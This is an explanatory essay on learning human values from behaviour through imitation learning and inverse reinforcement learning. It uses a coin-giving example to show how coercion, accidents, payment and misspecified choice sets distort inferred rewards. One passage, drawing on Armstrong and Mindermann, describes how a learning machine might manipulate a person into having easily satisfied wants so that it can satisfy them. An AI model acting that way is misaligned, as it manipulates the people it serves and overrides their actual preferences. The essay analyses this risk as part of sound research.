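# Learning Human Values from Accidental, Coerced and Self-Interested Behaviour

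## How machines learn from what people do

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are two families of methods for training a machine on records of what people do. In imitation learning, a program learns to act as the person acted. In IRL, a program infers what the person wanted and expresses it as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. Designers who use either method usually assume that the person chose the act and that the act reflects the person's values. This is often true, but people also drop things, hand their wallets to robbers, smoke when they wish they didn't and help others because they are paid to, and a log of such behaviour can look exactly like a log of free and considered choices.

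Learning from behaviour appeals to designers because values are hard to write down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. No one has a ready formula for a well-cleaned table or a well-scrambled egg, but most people can produce both, so a recording of a person at work can stand in for the formula. In this field, a *demonstration* is any recorded human behaviour that a learner trains on, whether or not the person meant it as a lesson.

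### Imitation learning

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action) by observing and imitating one or more "proficient agents", together called the expert. The data are typically pairs of a situation and the action the expert took in it. In the paper's example, a car comes to a crossroads and the expert turns right. The learner receives "turn right" as the answer for that situation, but no information about why the expert turned right or how close the expert came to turning left.

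The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which treats the pairs as a prediction problem. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure as collecting demonstrations, choosing a model such as a neural network and a measure of the gap between its actions and the expert's, and adjusting the model until the gap is small. But small errors accumulate, each taking the model further from the situations the expert visited, until it has to act where it has no examples. One remedy is to let the model run, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and train it again on the answers.

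Sources differ on how much imitation learning assumes about the expert being copied. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal, or at least good. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes the stricter assumption that the expert acts optimally and that the data directly give the correct action for any situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in economics, write that one can learn a person's decision rule from enough pairs of situations and actions without assuming that the actions were optimal. These positions are compatible. The fitting procedure works as well on bad behaviour as on good, so a copy of a careless expert will be careless in the same places. The assumption of good behaviour matters only when a designer uses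 the copy and expects it to do well.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and a program finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead uses measurements of a person's behaviour over time to try to determine the reward function that the person is optimising. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish IRL from imitation by saying that imitation is about "how" the expert does the task, while IRL is about "why".

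A driver who takes a longer, flatter road instead of the shortest one reveals something about how much extra distance they will accept to avoid hills. One such trip is weak evidence, but a great many trips together show how drivers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against each other. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project that inferred these trade-offs from Google Maps data by fitting a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning.

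IRL assumes more about the demonstrator than imitation does, because inferring values from actions requires a model of how values produce actions. The classic model is that the person acts optimally, or nearly so. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) calls this IRL's "fundamental assumption" but adds that it rarely holds, for reasons such as the difficulty of steering robots from a distance, the number of joints to control, and the limits of human cognition. These all limit the skill of people who are trying to show the robot the right thing, whereas a person acting under threat or for a bribe may be perfectly skilled.

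### The Boltzmann model

Early IRL methods treated the demonstration as a clear winner that had to beat every alternative under the reward function. Real behaviour is too untidy for that, and the usual replacement is a person who tends towards better options without always taking the best one. Such a person is *Boltzmann-rational*: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(beta × reward). Written out, for an option c, a reward function r and a choice set C,

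P(c | r, C) = exp(beta × r(c)) ÷ [the sum of exp(beta × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C]

The choice set contains the options the person could have taken or, from the learner's side, the options it assumes the person had. Beta, the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow reward. As *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, behaviour is fully random at beta = 0 and approaches the optimum as beta grows without limit. Economists have long used the same formula, which they call multinomial logit.

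Run backwards, the formula turns an observed choice into a belief about values. The learner starts with a prior, P(r), a probability for each candidate reward function before it has seen anything. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability after seeing the choice:

P(r | c, C) = P(c | r, C) × P(r) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the posteriors add up to one. A reward function gains probability when it made the observed act likely and loses probability when it made the act surprising. With a handful of candidates the sum is arithmetic. With realistic reward functions the exact posterior is usually out of reach, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and researchers approximate it.

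*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this approach to many kinds of human signal. It treats each signal as a choice, often an implicit one, that is approximately rational for the reward the person has in mind. To use a new kind of signal, a designer has to specify the options the person was choosing among and a grounding function, which maps each option to robot behaviour. For example, a person who can switch a robot off chooses between "off" and "do nothing". "Off" corresponds to the robot stopping where it is for the rest of the task, and "do nothing" to the robot carrying on. If the person switches it off, the robot can infer that its plan was worse than stopping.

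People give the robot much of this information without intending to. Jeon and colleagues distinguish what people purposefully communicate from what they "leak". One of their examples is a row of shoes at an entrance. Someone took the trouble to line them up, so the arrangement is evidence about what that person likes. Incidental behaviour can be as informative as deliberate teaching, provided the designer has correctly identified the options the person was choosing from.

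Most records of behaviour don't list the options a person had, so the learner has to guess them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, fuller bag beside it will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

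### Ten coins

For example, a person has ten coins and can keep them or give them to a stranger. Keeping them is worth 0. Giving them away is worth −10 + 10w, where −10 is the person's loss and w is how much they value a coin for the stranger relative to a coin for themselves. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a similar split for groups of agents, with one prior over how altruistic each agent is and another over what each wants for itself.

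Suppose there are only two kinds of person, indifferent (w = 0) and caring (w = 1.5). Before any observation, the learner gives each kind a probability of one half, and it assumes beta is 0.2.

| | Indifferent (w = 0) | Caring (w = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for handing over | −10 | 5 |
| exp(0.2 × reward) | 0.135 | 2.718 |
| Chance of handing over | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| Belief before the transfer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
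| Belief after one transfer | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Keeping the coins has a reward of 0, so it contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum. The caring person's chance of handing them over is therefore 2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 1) = 0.731, and the indifferent person's is 0.135 ÷ (0.135 + 1) = 0.119. The learner then sees the person hand over the coins once. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the probability that the person is caring becomes 0.731 ÷ (0.731 + 0.119) = 0.86.

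The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two chances. A caring person is about 6.1 times as likely to hand over the coins as an indifferent one. If the person had kept them, the probability of "caring" would have fallen to 0.23. Two independent transfers would raise it to 0.97.

The answer also depends on beta. When beta is 0.05, choices follow reward only loosely, and one transfer raises the learner's probability to only 0.60. When beta is 1, the learner is almost certain. The choice set matters less in this example. Adding a third option of giving five coins lowers the probability after a gift of ten from 0.86 to 0.85.

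An imitation learner records the same event as a single pair, with the situation "ten coins in hand, stranger present" and the action "hand over ten coins". Behaviour cloning fits a policy that reproduces the pair, so the program hands over ten coins when it has ten coins and a stranger is present. It doesn't estimate w or whether the person cared. It also doesn't identify which features of the scene mattered, so if the person was wearing a hat, the hat becomes part of the situation too. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists separating relevant from irrelevant detail in a demonstration among the central difficulties of the method.

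### Where the 0.86 comes from, and when it fails

The calculation assumed that the transfer was uncoerced, intended and unrewarded. If any of these assumptions is false, the calculation still gives 0.86, but that figure is wrong.

If the stranger had a knife, keeping the coins was no longer worth 0, and an indifferent person would very probably have handed them over too. If the person had mistaken the purse for an empty one, they weren't choosing whether to give away ten coins, and they would have been about as likely to hand it over whatever they felt about strangers. If a bystander had promised twenty coins for the gesture, an indifferent person would have had good reason to make it. In each of these situations, the true probabilities for the two kinds of person are closer together than 0.731 and 0.119, so the ratio drops towards 1 and the belief should drop back towards the 0.5 it started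 from. A learner that doesn't know about the knife, the mistake or the promise will still arrive at 0.86.

Lowering beta does not fix this. It weakens the inference from every transfer, including sincere gifts, and it misdescribes the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) states that the Boltzmann model captures an inability to optimise the true reward, but someone who gives up ten coins at knifepoint is optimising perfectly well. The learner is wrong about which options the person had and what they were worth. This is a form of misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's model of the person and the real person. In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that some mistakes about the choice set make no difference on average, while the worst lead the robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

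### Learning a value and copying an act

Both learners would hand over the coins if the same situation came up again, but they can act differently when it changes. Suppose a toll now takes half of any gift, so the stranger receives only five of the ten coins. For a caring person, handing over the coins is now worth −10 + 5 × 1.5 = −2.5, which is worse than keeping them. A program that has learned w = 1.5 can work this out without seeing any examples of the toll. The imitator, which has no such examples to copy, will most likely still hand over the coins. This is the usual argument for IRL. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues more generally that a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function carries over.

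Copying a person's behaviour and inferring their reward give different results even when the situation stays the same. Over a hundred meetings, a caring person with beta = 0.2 hands over the coins about 73 times and keeps them about 27 times. A cloned policy that matches those frequencies reproduces the 27 lapses. A program that infers w = 1.5 and then maximises the reward hands over the coins every time.

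A machine can learn a human value without adopting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can teach as well as act. They point out that people's morning behaviour often conveys a desire for coffee, and that a robot should learn this without coming to want coffee itself. Their robot's fixed aim is to maximise the human's reward function, whatever that turns out to be. A machine that only imitates people can't separate their values from its own aims in this way, because it learns only their actions.

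A learned value is useful because it applies in many situations, but for the same reason an error in it can do more harm. Suppose the owner handed over the ten coins at knifepoint. The imitator learns only to give coins to strangers in scenes that resemble the robbery. The IRL program infers with fair confidence that its owner values a stranger's coin at one and a half times their own, and it will apply that estimate when it manages the owner's savings.

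## Working out what kind of act was observed

The designer has to decide what kind of act a recording shows before inferring anything from it, because a program that doesn't know about the robber's knife treats a robbery as a gift. In an online post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots flying a plane. Someone attacks one of them, and he hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what went on in his mind before he struck, which the video can't show. A designer who runs the video through off-the-shelf software for labelling actions has already assumed an answer, probably without noticing.

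For each demonstration, a designer can ask whether the person intended the movement, what else they could have done, whom they meant to benefit, whether they meant it as a lesson, and whether they agreed to the recording.

### Intention, force and ignorance

Aristotle, in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, calls an act involuntary if it happens by force or through ignorance. An act is forced only if its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone away. A person acts through ignorance when they don't know the particulars, such as what they are doing or to whom. One of his examples is a man who fires a catapult when he only meant to show how it works. In the coin example, a thief who prises open the person's fingers uses force. A person who hands over a purse they believe to be empty acts through ignorance.

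Designers can also use Aristotle's test for acts done in ignorance. He calls such an act involuntary if the person regrets it on learning the facts, and only "not voluntary" if they don't mind. The reaction is evidence about what the person would have chosen had they known.

Aristotle places "mixed" acts between voluntary and involuntary ones. One example is a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do this for its own sake, but any sensible person would do it to save the ship and crew. Aristotle thinks such acts are closer to voluntary, because the captain chooses the act at that moment and moves his own limbs. IRL can learn a lot from the captain, since his choice shows that he values the crew's lives above the cargo. But a program that doesn't know about the storm will wrongly infer that he wanted to get rid of the cargo.

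### Threats and offers

A robber with a knife and a bystander with a purse of money both attach a consequence to what the person does with the ten coins. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) defines a threat as a proposal that makes the consequences of the person's action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer as one that makes them better. The robber is making a threat because he makes keeping the coins worse, while the bystander is making an offer because the money makes giving them away better and leaves the consequences of keeping them unchanged.

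The difficulty is that "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagines an owner who beats a slave every morning and says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick compares the proposal with whichever course the recipient would prefer, which makes it a threat.

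The Boltzmann formula can't capture this distinction. Suppose the bystander offers twenty coins for the gift. Giving is then worth 10 to the indifferent person and 25 to the caring one, and keeping is worth 0. Suppose instead that the robber will do twenty coins' worth of harm to anyone who keeps their coins. Giving is again worth −10 and 5, but keeping is now worth −20. The gaps between the options are the same in both cases, so the chances of handing over the coins are too: 0.88 for the indifferent person and 0.99 for the caring one. Either way, the learner's belief in "caring" should rise only from 0.50 to 0.53.

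The distinction between threats and offers affects what a machine should do next. Nozick observes that a rational person would normally be willing to enter a situation where someone makes them an offer, but not one where someone threatens them. A machine that has learned its owner's values should therefore steer the owner away from robbers, even though it learns equally little from the robbery and the bribe about how much the owner cares for strangers.

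### Beneficiaries, lessons and consent

The w in the coin example measures how much the person values the stranger's coins, but they may be giving for someone else's sake, perhaps to repay a friend's debt or to impress someone across the street. The reward function then has to include that other person, or the model will attribute the whole gift to concern for the stranger. The evidence also changes if the person means the act as a lesson, because people who are teaching choose acts that make their goal obvious.

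Consent to being recorded doesn't fit into the formula. A secret recording can be excellent evidence, sometimes better than an agreed one, because nobody is performing for the camera. But the designer has no permission to use it, and the person has had no chance to correct it by explaining that they dropped the coins. Consent also affects whose behaviour gets into the data, since people who agree to be filmed may differ from those who refuse. People may also agree under pressure. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, warned in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer freely.

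### From the kind of act to the learner's model

Once the designer has an answer, it has to go somewhere in the model. The table shows which part each kind of act changes.

| Kind of act | With the coins | What changes in the learner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Free and informed | The person decides to give ten coins | Nothing |
| Forced | A thief prises the hand open | Choice set: only one option, so no evidence about values |
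| Slip or reflex | The purse falls at the stranger's feet | Noise: a chance of transfer that doesn't depend on values |
| Done on a false belief | The person thinks the purse is empty | Beliefs: the reward comes from what the person expected to happen |
| Done under threat | The stranger has a knife | Choice set: "keep the coins and stay unhurt" is no longer in it |
| Done for payment | A bystander promises twenty coins | Reward: a term for the payment |
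| Done under orders | An employer tells a cashier to pay | Reward: a penalty for refusing, and perhaps a wish to obey |
| Habit | The person gives to everyone who asks, without thinking | Noise: the act follows past repetition more than present reward |
| Lesson | A parent gives while a child watches | Reward: a term for what the child learns |

The boundaries between these parts aren't sharp. In the economists' version of IRL, as Rawat and Rust describe it, people always choose the best option, and what looks like noise comes from facts that they see and the analyst doesn't. This works well if those facts push people in random directions, but a threat with a knife pushes everyone in the same direction.

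### Three hard cases

A company might hire someone to stack shelves so that a robot can learn from the recordings. The worker moves intentionally, is offered a wage, deliberately demonstrates the task, and has consented. Inferring that the worker likes stacked shelves would still be a mistake. The recordings reflect what the company asked for and what the pay encourages, so a worker paid by the shelf will rush. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes between using IRL to copy behaviour and using it to understand someone's motives. For copying, the inferred preferences can be wrong as long as they help reproduce the behaviour. The worker's motives therefore hardly matter when training the robot, but they matter a great deal if someone later reuses the data to estimate what workers care about.

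A soldier who obeys an order also acts on purpose, but refusing may mean prison. For a conscript, this looks like a threat. A volunteer accepted military discipline on joining, so punishment for disobedience is part of the normal course of events, and Nozick's test gives a less clear answer. The soldier's act may also be better evidence of the commander's aims than of the soldier's. The soldier's own values show most clearly where the order leaves them a choice, such as how much care to take to spare bystanders.

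The employee whose company records their screen to train software is the hardest of the three cases, because the kind of act changes from minute to minute. Some clicks follow company rules, some work around bad software and some are mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. A program that learns goals from keystrokes might conclude that the person intends to keep resetting passwords. Consent also depends on when the company asks. If it tells existing staff to accept recording or leave, it makes their position worse than it was, which is a threat. The same condition in a new applicant's contract is usually an offer. An employee who expects the software to replace them also has a reason not to show it their best work.

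### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can answer these questions about a person's mind. They divide a person into a reward function, which holds what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's good sense, bias and confusion. A planner and a reward function fit the person if running the planner on the reward produces the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for the observer, in which it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

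Any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to conclude that a machine trying to help may, whatever it does, fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

The obvious reply is that a planner that ignores its input is absurd, and that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, will get rid of it. Most of the paper is about why this fails. The measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any pair that fits already contains the behaviour, because running one on the other produces it. So no pair can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. But three absurd pairs come very close to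 that minimum:

- The person wants nothing, so every outcome is worth 0, and the planner simply outputs what they do.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each act they perform and 0 for any other, and always takes the best act available.
- The person hates exactly what they do, and always takes the worst act available.

An absurd account of a person's behaviour needs only the behaviour plus a few lines of code. A sensible account must also state how strong each of the person's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A sensible account must include the size of that effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. We can't work out these figures from the behaviour alone, because people from different cultures, and sometimes the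 same person on different days, disagree about what is irrational. The sensible account is therefore longer, so Occam's razor favours the absurd ones.

The absurd pairs are provably short in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, and adding running time to the measure doesn't change the result much. The claim that the sensible account is longer is a conjecture, supported mainly by centuries of failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. A worse problem doesn't depend on this conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the sensible reward function and make the planner seek the least reward instead of the most, the new pair produces the same behaviour and is about as short as the original. But a machine that maximised the new reward function would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

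### The same argument with ten coins

In the first section, the caring person with beta = 0.2 handed over the coins in 73 of 100 meetings. Under the Boltzmann model, that rate depends only on beta multiplied by the reward, so anyone for whom the product is 1 hands over the coins equally often. A negative beta describes someone who tends to choose what they like least. The last column shows what each person would do if a toll took half of the gift.

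| Person | Beta | Reward for handing over | Chance of handing over | Chance with the toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring (w = 1.5) | 0.2 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Very caring but erratic (w = 3) | 0.05 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Indifferent, choosing backwards (w = 0) | −0.1 | −10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mirror image of the caring person | −0.2 | −5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| No wants, fixed behaviour | any | 0 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

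The mirror image dislikes their own coins as much as the caring person likes theirs, and dislikes the stranger's coins one and a half times as much. Changing the situation by adding a toll removes some of the ambiguity, because it distinguishes the caring person from the erratic and the indifferent ones. But no toll can distinguish the caring person from their mirror image or from the person with no wants.

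The ambiguity is more dangerous when the machine can influence the person it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann point to systems that show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from the purchases that people like the product. They model a person whose behaviour the machine can override. Two of the explanations that fit the resulting behaviour are that the person now wants what the machine made them do, and that the person's wants are unchanged and the machine has overridden them. If the machine gives the first explanation any probability, it may have a reason to interfere, because it could give the person wants that are easy to satisfy and then satisfy them.

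### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. Their opening example is a graduate student who begins a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that assumes random errors around the best choice can't distinguish this misjudgement from a wish to finish late.

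Shah and colleagues accepted that the task is impossible without assumptions. Both of their methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes that the designer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and learns from those how the person plans. The other assumes that the person is close to optimal, so it first trains a neural network to plan like a perfect agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the data.

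They tested both on simulated people moving around small grids with a few rewarding squares. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident or too cautious, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the simulated people also made random errors. The score was the reward a machine would earn by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum.

| What the learner did | Average score |
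|---|---|
| Assumed a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

The last line is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts. Without some assumption that people pursue what they want, the network finds a planner and rewards that fit the behaviour, but the rewards are useless. Learning the planner did better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was a crude planner. When the simulated person really was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the method with known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit and recommended a middle ground that builds in known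 human biases. All of their demonstrators were simulated, and none acted under threat or by accident. Their central assumption would be a poor fit for someone who did, because people choose differently under threat.

### Stated assumptions and further evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, even though the argument applies to them as much as to machines. So people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a designer can write some of them down. For example, assuming that people rarely choose the option they like least rules out the mirror image, in which someone's preferences are the reverse of what their choices suggest, and assuming that people fear knives helps explain why a robbery victim hands over the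 money.

A learner with good assumptions about a person's bias can sometimes infer more about their preferences than it could if they were rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their path reveals nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, so a learner that knows they are an optimist can infer which one they prefer.

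Further evidence helps in the same way. Someone who asks for their coins back probably didn't mean to give them. If one transfer in ten is a mistake, and people ask for the coins back after nine in ten mistaken transfers but only one in twenty deliberate ones, a request raises the probability of a mistake from 0.10 to 0.67. Aristotle's test of regret works like this, and so does asking the person. Speech and regret are still behaviour, though, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument covers them too. They help only because the designer assumes that people who regret something usually say so, which is a much safer assumption than one about why people hand over coins.

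Observing the person again under different conditions is often the most direct test. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and be counting on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would usually show which one she has. For the coins, the designer would look for a meeting with no knife, no bystander and no confusion about the purse. Most such comparisons assume that the person hasn't changed between observations, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* criticises earlier work on modelling human error for treating people's behaviour as fixed over time.

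If no test is available, the designer can keep every explanation that fits the observed behaviour and look for actions that are acceptable under all of them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a related approach to an agent's beliefs about the world. It examines which actions the agent might take in a new situation, given all the beliefs that fit its past behaviour.

### How far a wrong model distorts the answer

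*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two ways a learner's model of a person can be wrong. Behavioural misspecification means the person doesn't choose in the way the model assumes, as when a knife is missing. Statistical misspecification means the model is too limited to represent its own targets. A larger network can fix only the statistical kind.

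*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows which errors the standard models can tolerate. A learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates none, but one that assumes Boltzmann choice will still identify the best course of action if the real person takes every action with some probability and the best ones most often. Designers can usefully check for this condition. A robbery violates it because the indifferent person's most likely act at knifepoint is to hand over the coins, which is the worse option by the values the learner is trying to recover.

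If the learner has to rank every course of action correctly, and not just find the best, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong beta. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong beta only multiplies the reward by a constant, as long as the learner allows the multiplied reward. The coin example doesn't meet this condition, because the model fixes the person's own loss at −10. A learner that assumes beta = 0.4 when the truth is 0.2 will explain the caring person's 73% with w = 1.25 instead of 1.5. It still ranks giving above keeping. But if a toll takes a quarter of the gift, the learner will conclude that the caring person would rather keep, when they would rather give.

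Errors about the situation are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all behaviour identically, to 1. They show that however slightly the learner is wrong about what follows from each action, or about the discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay), the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach about 0.5, where the two are close to unrelated. For the discount rate γ, the reason is that one can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state, without changing behaviour. Over a long sequence of moves the additions cancel, leaving only a term for the starting state, so the learner can't detect them. With a slightly different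 γ they no longer cancel, and since Φ can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh the real reward.

When someone hands over coins at knifepoint, a learner that misses the knife makes a large error about what follows from an action, because it predicts that keeping the coins would lead to an ordinary evening.

Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to an almost opposite reward function. With beta = 0.2, a person with w = 1.01 hands over the coins 50.5% of the time, and a person with w = 0.99 hands them over 49.5% of the time. The first prefers giving and the second prefers keeping, but it would take tens of thousands of meetings to tell them apart. Mistaking one for the other costs only a tenth of a coin, and the result looks worse than it is because the measure used to compare reward functions ignores the size of the stakes. Steinhardt and Evans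 give a high-stakes example in which someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that infers the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so that better models of people reliably give better estimates of their values. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it is unclear how often their main technical condition holds. Skalse and Abate's own results describe the worst case, and they acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid it. The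 hopeful view is probably closer to the truth when there is a single unknown number such as w, but it only helps if the model is nearly right to begin with. A learner that doesn't know about the knife estimates that an indifferent person hands over the coins 12% of the time, when the true figure is close to 100%, and an error in proportion to that is still large.

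## Accidents and mistakes

Unintended outcomes differ in what a learner can infer from them about a person's values. If someone's purse falls at a stranger's feet, the learner can infer nothing about how much the owner values the stranger having coins. If someone tries to give the stranger a coin and it rolls into a drain, the learner can infer a wish to give by looking at what the person was attempting. If someone hands over all ten coins without a thought because they take them for worthless tokens, the learner can mostly infer what that person believes about the coins.

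### Adding accidents to the coin example

Suppose that one meeting in five is an accident, in which the coins change hands half the time whatever the person values. The learner can use a *mixture model*, which assumes that each record comes from one of two processes without knowing which:

P(hand over | w) = 0.8 × [the Boltzmann chance for w] + 0.2 × 0.5

This gives 0.685 for the caring person and 0.195 for the indifferent one. After one transfer, the probability that the person is caring is 0.685 ÷ (0.685 + 0.195) = 0.78, down from 0.86 in the original calculation.

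The same figures give a 0.77 probability that the transfer was intentional. A common shortcut uses this probability as a weight, raising the probability of the transfer under each hypothesis to the power 0.77. The record then counts as about three quarters of a record, and the resulting belief is 0.80. Another shortcut lowers beta, and a value of 0.144 instead of 0.2 happens to give the same belief as the mixture, 0.78.

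These methods differ with a hundred coins, where giving is worth −100 to the indifferent person and 50 to the caring one, even though they look interchangeable with ten.

| What the learner does with one transfer | Belief in "caring", ten coins | Belief in "caring", a hundred coins |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it whole | 0.86 | above 0.999 |
| Lowers beta to 0.144 | 0.78 | above 0.999 |
| Weights it by the probability that it was meant | 0.80 | above 0.999 |
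| Uses the mixture | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Discards it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the Boltzmann model, an indifferent person almost never gives away a hundred coins, so a single transfer looks like overwhelming evidence of caring, even if we count it at only four fifths of its strength. In the mixture model, an indifferent person loses the coins by accident in one meeting out of ten, however many coins there are, so a caring person is at most nine times as likely as an indifferent one to transfer them in a given meeting.

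The mixture's weakness is that the designer has to supply the accident rate. People probably hold a hundred coins more tightly than ten, and if accidents happen in only one meeting in twenty, the 0.90 becomes 0.975. The designer can't infer the rate from the log of transfers, which is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A person with w = 1.39 who never has accidents hands over the coins as often as a person with w = 1.5 who has an accident in one meeting in five.

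That comparison also shows when a designer can leave accidents out of the model. Over many meetings, a learner that ignores them will estimate w at 1.39 for the caring person, a small error. For the indifferent person it will estimate 0.29 instead of 0, because accidents that go either way half the time pull every estimate towards w = 1. Ignoring accidents is therefore good enough when they are rare, stakes are modest and the designer doesn't need to know whether someone cares a little or not at all.

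Lowering beta suits mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise, such as hasty choices between similar options. Weighting suits modest stakes, if the weights are reliable. Discarding records is fine when there are plenty of others and the reason for discarding has nothing to do with values, such as a broken camera. But it can badly mislead when the designer doubts only one kind of act. For example, a caring person might hand over the coins in seven meetings out of ten. If the designer throws out all seven transfers as possible accidents, only the three refusals remain, and the estimated probability that the person is caring falls to 0.03.

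### Scores from people who watched

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) proposed getting the weights by asking people for a *confidence score*, the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the best policy and not from a worse one. In their example, professional basketball games average 14.3 turnovers, in which a team loses the ball, so a program that copies game footage will also copy the mistakes. Few people can play at that level, but an ordinary fan can recognise a bad pass and so could help score the footage.

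Wu and colleagues treat the recordings as a mixture of good and bad behaviour, and weight each one by its score divided by the average score. In the coin example, this can recover exactly what the designer wants. In a hundred meetings, a caring person hands over the coins about 68.5 times and keeps them 31.5 times, accidents included. If the scores correctly give the chance that this person meant each act, they are 0.85 for handing over the coins and 0.68 for keeping them. Multiplying the counts by these scores gives about 58.5 and 21.5, so the weighted rate of giving is 73%, the same as without accidents.

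But assigning those scores requires knowing that the person is caring. Someone who reads the log without knowing this would have to average over both kinds of person and assign scores of 0.77 and 0.82. The weighted rate of giving is then 67%, no better than the unweighted 68.5%. Scores help only if the scorer saw something that the log leaves out, such as the purse slipping from the person's hand. The method is also unsuitable for a single record, because each score is divided by the average score and a lone record therefore always has a weight of 1.

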